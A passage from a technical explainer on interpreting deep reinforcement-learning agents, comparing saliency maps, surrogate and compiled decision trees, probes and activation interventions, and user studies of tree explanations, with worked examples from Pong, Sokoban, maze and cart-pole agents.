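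In Pong, saliency maps for the deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that attends to everything relevant. Nothing in the maps indicated that the agents would fail when the enemy paddle disappeared. A saliency map shows where the network is sensitive, but it can't be used to distinguish an agent that follows the ball and aims past the enemy from one that uses the enemy to locate the ball.

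Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers on deep reinforcement learning. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three popular kinds of claim on agents trained with A2C, using versions of two games whose state they could edit.

- Breakout: the map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggests that the agent aims at gaps. When the researchers moved the whole brick pattern sideways or mirrored it, the gap was still there but the highlighting changed considerably. It depended on where the gap was.
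- Amidar, the displayed score: in this maze game, the map highlighted the score almost constantly. The researchers froze the score, reset it at intervals, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed by different amounts, while the highlighting stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was at most 0.27.
- Amidar, nearby enemies: enemies seemed to light up as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and highlighting, and moving the enemies closer or further away made no clear difference either.

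The Breakout test and the test with Amidar's enemies measured changes in the map but not in the agent's actions. They show that people read too much into the maps, but they don't show what the agents used instead. The score test is more informative because it also measured reward. The agent responded to the displayed score, but the map did not show which changes to the score would reduce its reward.

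Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent, but not for explaining it. They recommend stating each idea as a claim that an experiment could refute, which also works for trees. If a Pong tree tests the ball's height, the claim is that the agent will switch from down to up when the ball is moved from below its paddle to above it and the enemy paddle is held still.

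## Comparing the tree with the computation inside the network

Even a tree that matches the agent in every possible state may not show how the network computes its actions. For many agents, a program can calculate such a tree from the network's weights.

### Turning a network into a tree

The hidden units of a DQN are usually ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't, so in any given state each unit is either on or off. Here is a tiny network with two features, two hidden units and two actions:

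h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 1)

Q(left) = h₁ and Q(right) = h₂ + 0.5

Once we know which units are on, both Q-values are linear formulas:

| h₁ | h₂ | Region | Q(left) | Q(right) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0.5 | right |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ > 1 | 0 | x₂ − 0.5 | right |
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | left if x₁ − x₂ > 0.5, otherwise right |
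| on | on | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 1 | x₁ − x₂ | x₂ − 0.5 | left if x₁ − 2x₂ > −0.5, otherwise right |

The table is already an oblique tree. It tests whether h₁ is on, then whether h₂ is on, then which Q-value is higher. When h₁ is off, "right" always has the higher value, so the tree can skip the last test. The tree then has five tests and six leaves. For example, in the state x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, h₁ is on, h₂ is off, and 3 − 1 is more than 0.5, so the tree gives "left".

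Deeper networks work the same way. A unit in the second layer receives a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. Once we know which first-layer units are on, that sum is a linear function of the original features, so it gives another oblique split.

### How large the exact tree gets

A network with n hidden units, each on or off, has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. The tiny network has four patterns, and 32 units allow about 4.3 billion. Most of these patterns can't occur when there are few features. With two features, each unit in the first layer switches between on and off at a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. With cart-pole's four features, the limit is 41,449 pieces.

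In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) used this kind of limit to prove that the exact tree grows only polynomially with layer width if the number of features, layers and actions stays fixed. Their algorithm checks each branch before creating it and leaves out only those that no state can reach, so the tree stays exact. They call the result a soft decision tree, but each state follows a single path, as in an ordinary oblique tree.

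Converting small networks for mountain car and cart-pole into trees took less than a minute each. A mountain-car network with one hidden unit became a tree with three leaves. As the networks got larger, the trees grew faster for cart-pole than for mountain car, because cart-pole has more features. The trees were meant for formal verification, which ran up to 21 times faster on the tree for mountain car and twice as fast for cart-pole.

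In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) trained small networks so that the exact trees would be short. These networks output continuous actions, so each leaf holds a linear formula for the action rather than a choice between Q-values. With a single hidden unit, a mountain-car policy could be simplified to accelerating left if the car is moving left and accelerating right otherwise. The exact version scored 92.8, and the simplified version scored 92.2.

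A network with 32 hidden units gives a tree of depth 32. Orfanos and Lelis prune such trees by removing every branch the network didn't use while it played, and report depths of about 8 to 12. Each reported depth is the logarithm of the number of activation patterns the network used in 100 episodes, so these depths correspond to roughly 200 to 5,000 linear formulas. On HalfCheetah, increasing the hidden units from six to 32 raised the return from 7,741 to 11,428, but the larger network used about 2,000 patterns.

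Dropping unused branches also removes the guarantee that the tree matches the network in every state. The pruned tree still matches the network in the recorded states, but it may differ in others, as a tree fitted to recorded play may.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, makes the same distinction for surrogates in general, between those that equal the original model on every input and those that only match it on a finite sample. An exact tree compiled from the network's weights is the first kind, and a tree fitted to the agent's behaviour is the second. A fitted tree can be as small as the reader likes, but someone has to measure how well it matches the agent. A compiled tree doesn't need that measurement, but the network determines its size.

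Checking whether a fitted tree exactly matches the original model is hard in general. Even when the original model is a collection of trees instead of a network, deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to it is NP-hard, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

### Same actions, different networks

A compiled tree contains some information about the network's internals, because most of its tests check whether a hidden unit is switched on. But a tree can match the network's every action without including any of the hidden units' switching points. The tiny network goes left exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 and x₁ − 2x₂ > −0.5. A tree with these two tests and three leaves always chooses the same action as the network, even though the hidden units switch on elsewhere, h₁ at x₁ − x₂ = 0 and h₂ at x₂ = 1.

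Different networks can also share a tree. Add a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and add its output to both Q-values. In the state x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, the Q-values change from 2 and 0.5 to 6 and 4.5, and the agent still goes left. The same holds for any function c(s) of the state:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) for every action a.

Suppose two networks differ in their internal computation, and the second network's Q-values equal the first's plus an amount c(s) that depends on the state but not on the action. Both networks choose the same actions, because the same action has the highest Q-value in each state. A tree fitted to the actions therefore can't be used to distinguish the networks, and neither can a tree fitted to advantages, because c(s) cancels out when the state's value is subtracted from each Q-value.

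Fitting a tree to the Q-values would reveal c(s), but not every difference between networks. If h₁ is replaced with two identical copies, each contributing half as much to Q(left) as h₁ did, both Q-values stay the same in every state, so no method that uses only outputs can detect the change. Switching off a unit does reveal it. In the state x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, setting h₁ to zero in the original network lowers Q(left) from 2 to 0, and the agent goes right. Setting one of the two copies to zero lowers Q(left) only to 1, and the agent still goes left.

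### Probes and activation interventions

Researchers test claims about a network's internals mainly with probes and activation interventions. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a variable, such as the position of an object, from the network's activations (the outputs of its units). If it predicts the variable well, the activations contain information about that variable. In an activation intervention, researchers change the activations while keeping the input the same, and check whether the action changes.

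*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) points out that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. For example, a probe could read x₁ + x₂ perfectly from the third unit in the tiny network whenever the sum is positive, but changing that unit's output never changes the action.

Conversely, a unit can matter to the agent's play even if its output hardly differs between actions. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a PPO agent that plays Pong well with only three active units in one layer. One unit's separation score, which measures how much its output differs between actions, is 0.014, compared with 0.72 and 0.80 for the other two. Setting that unit to zero still cut the agent's game score from 19.4 to 7.4.

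The paper attributes the drop to the unit's role in estimating the value of the state. This can't be the whole explanation, because PPO uses its value estimate only in training, not to choose actions during play. The unit must also affect the actions, probably in combination with the other two. Scoring each unit separately would miss such a combined effect.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns the written reasoning of robot-control models, calls the two standards behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness can be judged from what a model does, while mechanistic faithfulness requires interventions on the intermediate steps. Agreement scores for surrogate trees measure behavioural faithfulness.

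### Units in a Q-network

Most detailed studies of game-playing agents' internals concern other types of network, but in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) studied DQNs with three layers of 64 units, which they trained on LunarLander and blackjack. For each unit in the last hidden layer, they searched for a logical formula that is true in the same states where the unit is on. They scored each formula by dividing the number of states where the formula is true and the unit is on by the number where at least one of these holds. The formula "left leg and right leg both touch the ground" scored 0.984 for one LunarLander unit.

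This score needs a baseline, for the same reason that action agreement does. A formula that is always true scores 0.95 for a unit that is on in 95% of states. Another LunarLander unit scored 0.999 with a five-term formula. That formula is true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the sideways velocity is between −0.34 and 0.48, as well as in some other cases. Those two conditions probably hold for most of a flight, so the unit may be on nearly all the time.

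To check that the units matter, Jiang and colleagues changed the input in a few example states. They moved a craft from the right of the landing pad to the left. A unit associated with the right-hand side switched off, and the agent switched from the left engine to the main engine. They conclude that this unit triggers the correction from the right. But moving the craft can also change all the other units. A direct test would be to leave the craft on the right, set only this unit to zero, and check whether the agent still fires the left engine.

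For units in the last hidden layer, part of this test needs only arithmetic, because the Q-values are weighted sums of their outputs. In blackjack, one unit is on when the dealer shows a 7 or higher. Its weights are −0.20 for sticking and −0.08 for taking a card. When the agent has 15 and the dealer shows a 9, the unit's output is 1.07, so it raises the Q-value of taking a card relative to that of sticking by 0.12 × 1.07 = 0.13. When the researchers changed the dealer's card to a 5, the unit switched off and the agent chose to stick. The unit accounts for 0.13 of the change in the gap between the Q-values, but we would need the size of the whole change to tell whether the unit determined the action.

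Another blackjack unit has weights of −0.148 for sticking and −0.268 for taking a card. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it lowers the values of both actions in almost-lost situations. Most of its effect is the same for both actions, like c(s) in the tiny network, and only the difference of 0.12 can affect the choice.

A surrogate tree for the blackjack agent could have shown that it sticks on high hands and takes a card on low ones. It would not have shown the shared part of that unit's effect, or that separate units respond to the hand and to the dealer's card. The experiments with changed inputs support claims about which features drive the actions, and a researcher can make those claims from a tree without examining the network's internals.

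### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on 8-by-8 boards. Its network has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

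Researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. Each probe was given only the network's 32 numbers for that square. After training on 3,000 episodes, the probes did far better on 1,000 others than probes given the board itself. The network therefore contains information about moves the agent hasn't made yet.

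The researchers then used the probes to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, 200 in which the agent had to travel and 200 in which it had to push a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size.

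| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern (%) | Agent's route: random (%) | Box's route: probe pattern (%) | Box's route: random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The evidence is strongest in the third layer and weakest for boxes in the first. Overall, the evidence shows that the agent acts on these internal predictions, but the evidence that it also evaluates and improves its plans comes mostly from examples, such as one in which it drops a blocked route and finds a longer one.

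A surrogate tree that tests only the current board would not have shown any of this. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the board stayed the same but the predictions in its network became more accurate. A tree without memory gives the same action at each of those steps, so it can't match an agent whose choice of action changes while it waits. A lookahead tree, such as SPOT's, wouldn't reveal the planning either.

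In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another agent with the same design in more detail. The agent has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. They inspected the channels by hand and found parts of the plan in 59 of them. For example, a high number on a square might mean that a box there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan channels.

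Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to force a different next move in 10,000 recorded steps. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when they used probes like those in the earlier studies. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. CART has the same problem when it chooses between correlated features.

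Their most useful finding for anyone who reads a tree is that the agent usually prefers the shorter of two routes even though its plan channels don't represent length. A surrogate tree could predict the agent's choice well by testing the difference in length, but the network computes the choice differently. Routes grow outwards from boxes and targets by a few squares in each round of computation, and once one has the stronger signal, it suppresses the others. Shorter routes usually win because they connect first. The researchers used this knowledge in two experiments that a tree based on route length would not have suggested. In one, they made the agent take the longer route. In the other, they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

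### The location of the cheese in a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

They began with a simple surrogate, a logistic regression that used three distances, such as the distance between the cheese and the corner, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was right in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach it. The Target-Model Skill formula gives this a score of about 0.38. A surrogate tree using the same distances could have similarly shown that the agent's goal depends partly on how close the cheese is.

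Neither model would show where the network represents the cheese. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network seemed to track the cheese's location. To test this, they ran the agent in one maze but replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

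The 11% is an important control because it shows that the channels also carry a little information about something other than the cheese. The 40% doesn't have to be close to 100% for the claim to hold, since the same turn at a fork can lead to many different places. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

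### A swap test for a tree node

The maze experiment tested a variable that the researchers had named themselves. The same method could test whether a node in a surrogate tree corresponds to something in the network:

1. Choose a test in the tree, such as "the ball is above the paddle", and a place in the network that might hold the answer. This could be a unit, a group of channels or a pattern found by a probe.
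2. Choose two states, a base and a source, in which the test has different answers.
3. Run the tree on the base state, but force the chosen test to give the source's answer. Record the action.
4. Run the network on the base state, but replace the activations at the chosen place with those from the source state. Record the action.
5. Repeat this for many pairs and count how often the two actions match.

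*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls this kind of swap an interchange intervention. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses it to compare a language model with readable algorithms, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same accuracy as its measure of faithfulness.

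The tiny network shows why this is stricter than action agreement. The tree with two tests matches every action, and we can pair its test "x₁ − x₂ > 0.5" with the unit h₁. In the source state, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, so the test is true and h₁ is 2.

| Base state | Normal action | Tree with the source's answer | Network with the source's h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.7 | right | left | left |
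| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 | right | right | left |

The tree and the network match on the first pair but not on the second. In the second base state, the tree moves on to its other test, x₁ − 2x₂ > −0.5, and calculates it from the unchanged features, while the network compares the swapped value, h₁ = 2, with Q(right) = 1.5. The tree compiled from the weights fails on this pair for the same reason. So a tree can agree with a network in every state and still describe a different computation. For a full match, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) requires the readable model to match the network under every input and every intervention on the paired variables.

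A limited literature search found no study that ran this test on a surrogate tree. The maze experiment comes closest, but it had no tree to make predictions and counted only how often the action changed.

Anyone who tries this should separately count the pairs in which the forced answer changes the tree's action, because the tree and the network can easily match when neither action changes. Swaps between states with the same answer, and swaps at random places in the network, would serve as controls. For a Pong agent, it would make sense to start with a tree test that uses the enemy's paddle, since experiments that changed the input have already shown that many agents depend on it.

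A failed swap can also mean that the researchers chose too small a part of the network. In the version of the tiny network with two copies of h₁, swapping one copy in the second base state raises Q(left) only to 1, and the agent still goes right. Swapping both raises it to 2, and the agent goes left. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) found a related problem in language models. In 171 of 185 runs, swapping two places at once made the predicted interaction between them more than ten times as visible as swapping one at a time.

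## Testing whether people can read and use the tree

A tree can match the agent's actions and even its internal computation but still be useless to people who can't follow it. A 2024 survey found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

A user study can test three different abilities:

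- Following the tree: can people work out which action the tree gives in a state?
- Predicting the agent: can people tell what the network will do?
- Finding faults: can people tell where the agent goes wrong, and why?

Someone can follow the three-leaf tree for the invented cart-pole agent correctly and still mispredict the agent. When the pole leans 4 degrees right and swings left at 60 degrees per second, following the tree gives the answer "right", but the agent pushes left. If the person adds that pushing right is a mistake, they have found a fault in the tree that the agent doesn't have.

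### Following the tree

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first posted in 2019), Silva, Killian and colleagues compared a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network as cart-pole policies. A decision list is a tree in which a "yes" to any test leads straight to an action. To keep the calculations short, the researchers limited the network's weights to two possible values and removed its activation functions. For each policy, fifteen people worked out the action in five states, then rated how readable and usable the policy was.

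Participants rated the tree and the list clearly higher than the network, and finished faster with both. After seeing the full network at the end, they consistently said they would have given up on it. However, Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, not how many answers were correct. The tree and the list were also tree policies, so following them was the same task as predicting the agent.

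The tree in the ReShap study was a separate model fitted to a PPO agent. Qian and colleagues showed the tree to 50 people and asked which action it would give in four MsPacman states. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They were not asked what the agent would do, so even perfect answers would show only that people can follow the tree.

The features also made the task odd, because a person can compare their values with thresholds without learning whether the agent is fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet. One question, for example, gave feature 2 as 6,909.615, feature 4 as 2,007.798 and feature 12 as 15,111.683. The researchers also had a language model explain one of the tree's decisions in plain English, but it mostly restated that feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs.

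The questions also fit the published tree poorly, because the tree first tests feature 13, which none of the four questions lists. People could still trace a path if unlisted features count as zero, but the questions may come from a different version of the tree. Qian and colleagues present the answers, times and trust ratings as charts and conclude that the method preserves comprehensibility and trust. The study had no second group that used another kind of explanation, or none, so it can't show that the tree helped.

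### Tree size

A tree with only 3 nodes is enough for one version of cart-pole, while VIPER's trees had 769 nodes for perfect play in Pong and 9,757 for HalfCheetah. Working out a single action from a large tree is much easier than reading the whole tree. If the Pong tree were balanced, reaching a leaf would take about nine tests. At ten seconds per test, working out one action would take a minute and a half, while reading all 384 tests would take over an hour.

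In 2025, Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 small policies and estimated both kinds of effort without human readers. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the size of the policy's code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

Before measuring, they rewrote each policy as plain Python with every operation written out. A linear policy for mountain car, for example, becomes three weighted sums, one per action, and then comparisons to find the largest. Without this rewriting, policies of the same type got almost the same scores regardless of size.

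On the classic control tasks, trees ran faster than neural networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The speed result agrees with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. But Kohler and colleagues didn't test people, and some operations that are trivial for a processor, such as multiplying two decimals, are tedious by hand. Their measures also don't account for what the features mean, so ReShap's tree would score the same if "feature 13" were the distance to the nearest ghost.

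Direct evidence that people struggle with large trees dates from the 1980s, when Donald Michie reported that chess experts had difficulty understanding a chess program whose full explanation was a complex decision tree. Roth and colleagues cite this report, and a finding that people prefer simpler explanations, as grounds for assuming that smaller trees are more interpretable. The assumption is reasonable, but people may prefer a simpler explanation without understanding the agent better.

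Pruning can make a tree much smaller. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* describes a method that repeatedly removes the least-visited nodes, as long as the return stays above a limit. It cut a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without loss. On a version of LunarLander with continuous actions, pruning from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average return from 237 to 206, although returns varied widely between episodes.

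Pruning a surrogate tree's least-visited nodes in this way may remove the ones that cover the emergencies people most want explained. It can also make the tree's actions differ more from the agent's while the return stays high. The paper also points out that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one, and that only user studies can show which measures of size matter.

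### Predicting the agent

Errors in reading the tree add to the tree's own errors. Suppose people read a tree correctly 90% of the time, and the tree matches the agent in 78% of states, as ReShap's tree did for the LunarLander DQN. If the two kinds of error are independent, a correct reading will give the agent's action in about 70% of states (0.9 × 0.78). A few misreadings will also give the agent's action by chance. A study should therefore ask people to predict the agent's action and score their answers against what the agent does.

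*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* describes a study that did this. In a simulated disaster, a medic and an engineer search a grid of rooms, clear rubble and rescue victims. Twenty-nine people, mostly students, watched an agent and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation and predicted again. There were four kinds of explanation:

- Tree prose: a language model's account of the agent's reasons, based on the tests along the surrogate tree's path.
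- Tree tests: the same path, written out as text.
- Prose without a tree: a language model's account based on recorded states and actions.
- Expert: an explanation by a person who knew the task.

People predicted significantly better with the tree prose than with the tree tests, the prose without a tree, or no explanation. The odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times as high with the tree prose, but the main text and the appendix differ on which of the three odds ratios belongs to which comparison. People didn't predict significantly better or worse with the tree prose than with the expert's explanations. That comparison rested on only 16 pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

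Both explanations came from the same path through the tree, but people did better when a language model had explained what the agent seemed to be trying to do. Anyone who plans to show people a tree may therefore need to give them more than the correct branch.

The design favoured the tree in two ways. The system gives an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action, so people never saw explanations from cases where the two disagreed. The agents also followed hand-written strategies, such as exploring every room before clearing any rubble, and a tree can probably capture these more easily than a trained network's behaviour. Part of the improvement over no explanation may also have come from people having a second try at the same question.

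### Finding and correcting faults

Someone who can predict an agent's single actions well may still not understand what the agent is trying to achieve. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so people could study hundreds of explanations and still miss the larger pattern. It proposes asking people to identify the goal instead.

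Towers and colleagues ran such a test with 100 people and four DQNs that played MsPacman. They trained one DQN to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as fast as possible. People saw a moment from a game with an explanation, then picked one of the four goals. None of the explanations was a tree, but one stated only the agent's next action, which is what a tree's leaf gives. With this explanation, people were right 28.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With video clips of the agent in similar situations during training, they were right 53.0% of the time.

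People have also used trees to correct an agent. In 2024, Paleja, Chang and colleagues, in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, had 50 people play a cooking game with a computer teammate, four times in each of two kitchens. One kitchen forced the players to cooperate, and the other made cooperation optional but rewarded it. Each of five groups had ten people:

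| Group | Teammate | What people could do between games |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Tree policy | See and change the tree |
| Update | Tree policy that retrained itself | See the new tree |
| View | Fixed tree policy | See the tree |
| Hidden tree | Same fixed tree policy | Nothing |
| Network | Neural network | Nothing |

The trees had only two or three leaves, so size was not much of an obstacle. Even so, people who could see the tree scored no better than those who played with the same tree hidden. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, but not in the other kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only view it. People who already knew decision trees well improved more in the kitchen with optional cooperation.

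The network group beat all four tree groups in the forced kitchen and all but the edit group in the optional one. The network was a stronger player from the start, so this result is weak evidence about readability. The comparison between the view and hidden-tree groups is fairer because their teammates were identical, but with ten people in each group, it could have missed a modest benefit from seeing the tree. Editing worked only because the tree chose the teammate's actions, which a surrogate tree doesn't do.

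A limited literature search found no study in which people used a surrogate tree to find a fault in an agent. The closest case is the Pong agent that followed the enemy's paddle, but the researchers who built that agent noticed the problem themselves and had to hide the enemy to confirm it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, and tested how accurately they recognised the causes of an agent's failures. This design would suit trees. Researchers could give one group a tree for a Pong agent known to follow the enemy's paddle, and count how many people in each group discover this.

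### Trust in inaccurate explanations

A tidy tree may make people trust an agent even if the tree describes it wrongly. The study by Towers and colleagues gives indirect evidence for this, because people also rated their confidence in each answer. The table shows how many of the 400 answers for each explanation people marked "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | All answers correct (%) | Confident answers | Confident answers correct (%) |
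|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips from training | 53.0 | 271 | 57 |
| Description of expected rewards | 34.9 | 180 | 37 |
| Statement of the next action | 28.7 | 220 | 28 |
| Saliency map | 22.5 | 188 | 24 |

With the saliency map, people were confident in nearly half of their answers even though they did no better than guessing. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't track their accuracy either, so a high rating for a tree, such as those in the studies by Silva and Qian and their colleagues, is weak evidence that people understood the agent. But Towers and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't show that the explanations caused the overconfidence.

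The disaster-rescue study addresses the worry more directly, because some of its explanations contained false statements. Whether people marked a statement as false had no significant relation to whether it was false. The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of marking a false statement as false runs from about a quarter of the odds for a true statement to ten times those odds, so people might have been fairly good at it. In interviews, some participants said they had liked an explanation even though it didn't match the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of some other agent.

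Trust also depends on things other than explanations. In the kitchen with optional cooperation, people trusted the neural network more than the hidden tree, although they could see neither. Paleja and colleagues found that people generally gave better ratings to teammates that performed better. An accurate tree could therefore rightly lower trust in a poor agent, but a study that measures success by higher trust would count this as a failure.

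None of these experiments varied a tree's accuracy and measured the effect on trust. Researchers could do this by giving one group a tree fitted to the agent, a second group an equally large tree fitted to a different agent, and a third group no tree. Each group would predict the agent's actions and decide when to overrule it. If the group with the wrong tree trusted the agent more than the group with no tree, but predicted its actions no better, that would confirm the worry.

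## Deciding whether to explain the network or replace it with the tree

A surrogate tree can mislead people because the network still chooses the actions. Replacing the network with the tree removes this problem, because the tree then correctly describes how the actions are chosen. In the invented Pong example, the network follows the enemy's paddle, but the surrogate tests the ball's height. If that tree plays the game itself, the ball does drive the actions. Moving the ball past the height of the agent's paddle changes the action, and moving the enemy doesn't.

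Even if the tree replaces the network that chooses actions, part of the system can remain unreadable, as in ReShap, where a neural network turns the screen into 16 numbered features. The tree may also contain bad tests, like the one on the enemy's height in INTERPRETER's Pong program, but people can see and edit them. The main question is then how much lower the tree's return is than the original network's.

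### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should design readable models for areas such as healthcare and criminal justice instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin thinks that explaining opaque models is likely to prolong bad practices and could do great harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's later proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. Under this rule, opaque models would probably be rare in such decisions.

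The usual reply is that some tasks have no small tree that performs well. Results from Vos and Verwer's optimiser, which searches for the best tree with at most seven tests, support both sides. Its trees came close to the best possible play on 8 of 13 tasks. On one of these, a navigation task, its seven-test tree did as well as the 68-test tree that another method needed to copy the best policy exactly. On the other five, its trees scored only 0.43 to 0.70, where 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible.

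However, the optimiser proved that its tree was the best of its size on only seven tasks, and its trees did well on all seven. It ran out of time on the five difficult tasks, so better small trees may exist for them. One of these five, the 12-by-12 frozen lake, has just 144 states. If two hours of computing can't prove that a tree is the best there, Rudin's standard of proof can't be met for most deep agents. It is more realistic to ask people to make several serious attempts to find a readable policy before they deploy a network. Those attempts should include oblique trees, since a shallow one solved LunarLander where single-feature trees failed.

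### What VIPER's proofs cover

Another reason to replace a network with a tree is that trees are easier to verify. A tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each. If the rules of the environment are known and simple enough, a program can check every possible game instead of a sample.

Bastani and colleagues did this in 2018 for a toy version of Pong. A paddle moves along the bottom of a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball bounces off the other three sides. The features are the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. A network played perfectly in 50 test games, and so did the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it. The researchers then tried to prove that the tree never loses:

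1. Take every state in which the ball is in the top half of the field and has a vertical speed between 1 and 2.
2. At those speeds, the ball needs at most 40 steps to travel down the field and back up.
3. Write the ball's motion and the tree's actions as linear inequalities for each of the 40 steps.
4. Use Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to search for a starting state from which the ball doesn't come back up.
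5. If there is no such state, the ball always returns to the top half. The same argument then covers its next descent, and every later one.

Z3 found a starting state from which the tree could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The tree had played 50 perfect games before this flaw was found, which isn't surprising. If one starting position in 1,000 leads to a loss, the tree has a 95% chance of winning 50 games in a row from random starting positions.

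The researchers examined the failure and found a group of states in which the tree's action was clearly poor. They added a test at the top of the tree that gives a safer action in those states. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem. After each repair, they ran the check again and proved that the tree never loses. Every check took less than five seconds.

Each proof applies to one tree in one environment, which is why a longer paddle could make the original tree safe. The inequalities don't include the network. The network didn't lose from the position where the tree lost, so it didn't share that fault. The repaired tree is safe from every starting position the proof covers, but Bastani and colleagues note that they have no way of knowing whether the network loses from some other position. The proof would also hold for the network if the tree matched it in every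 state, as a tree compiled from the network's weights does, but a fitted tree usually doesn't.

The researchers had no model of the rules for the real Atari Pong, so they proved a weaker result about how far the features can change before the tree's action changes. This requires finding the nearest leaf with a different action. For example, the three-leaf cart-pole tree pushes right at an angle of 4 degrees and an angular velocity of −60. The nearest leaf for pushing left begins at an angle of 1.5, so no change smaller than 2.5 in either feature can alter the tree's action. The proof holds for the tree, but the agent it was fitted to pushes left in that state.

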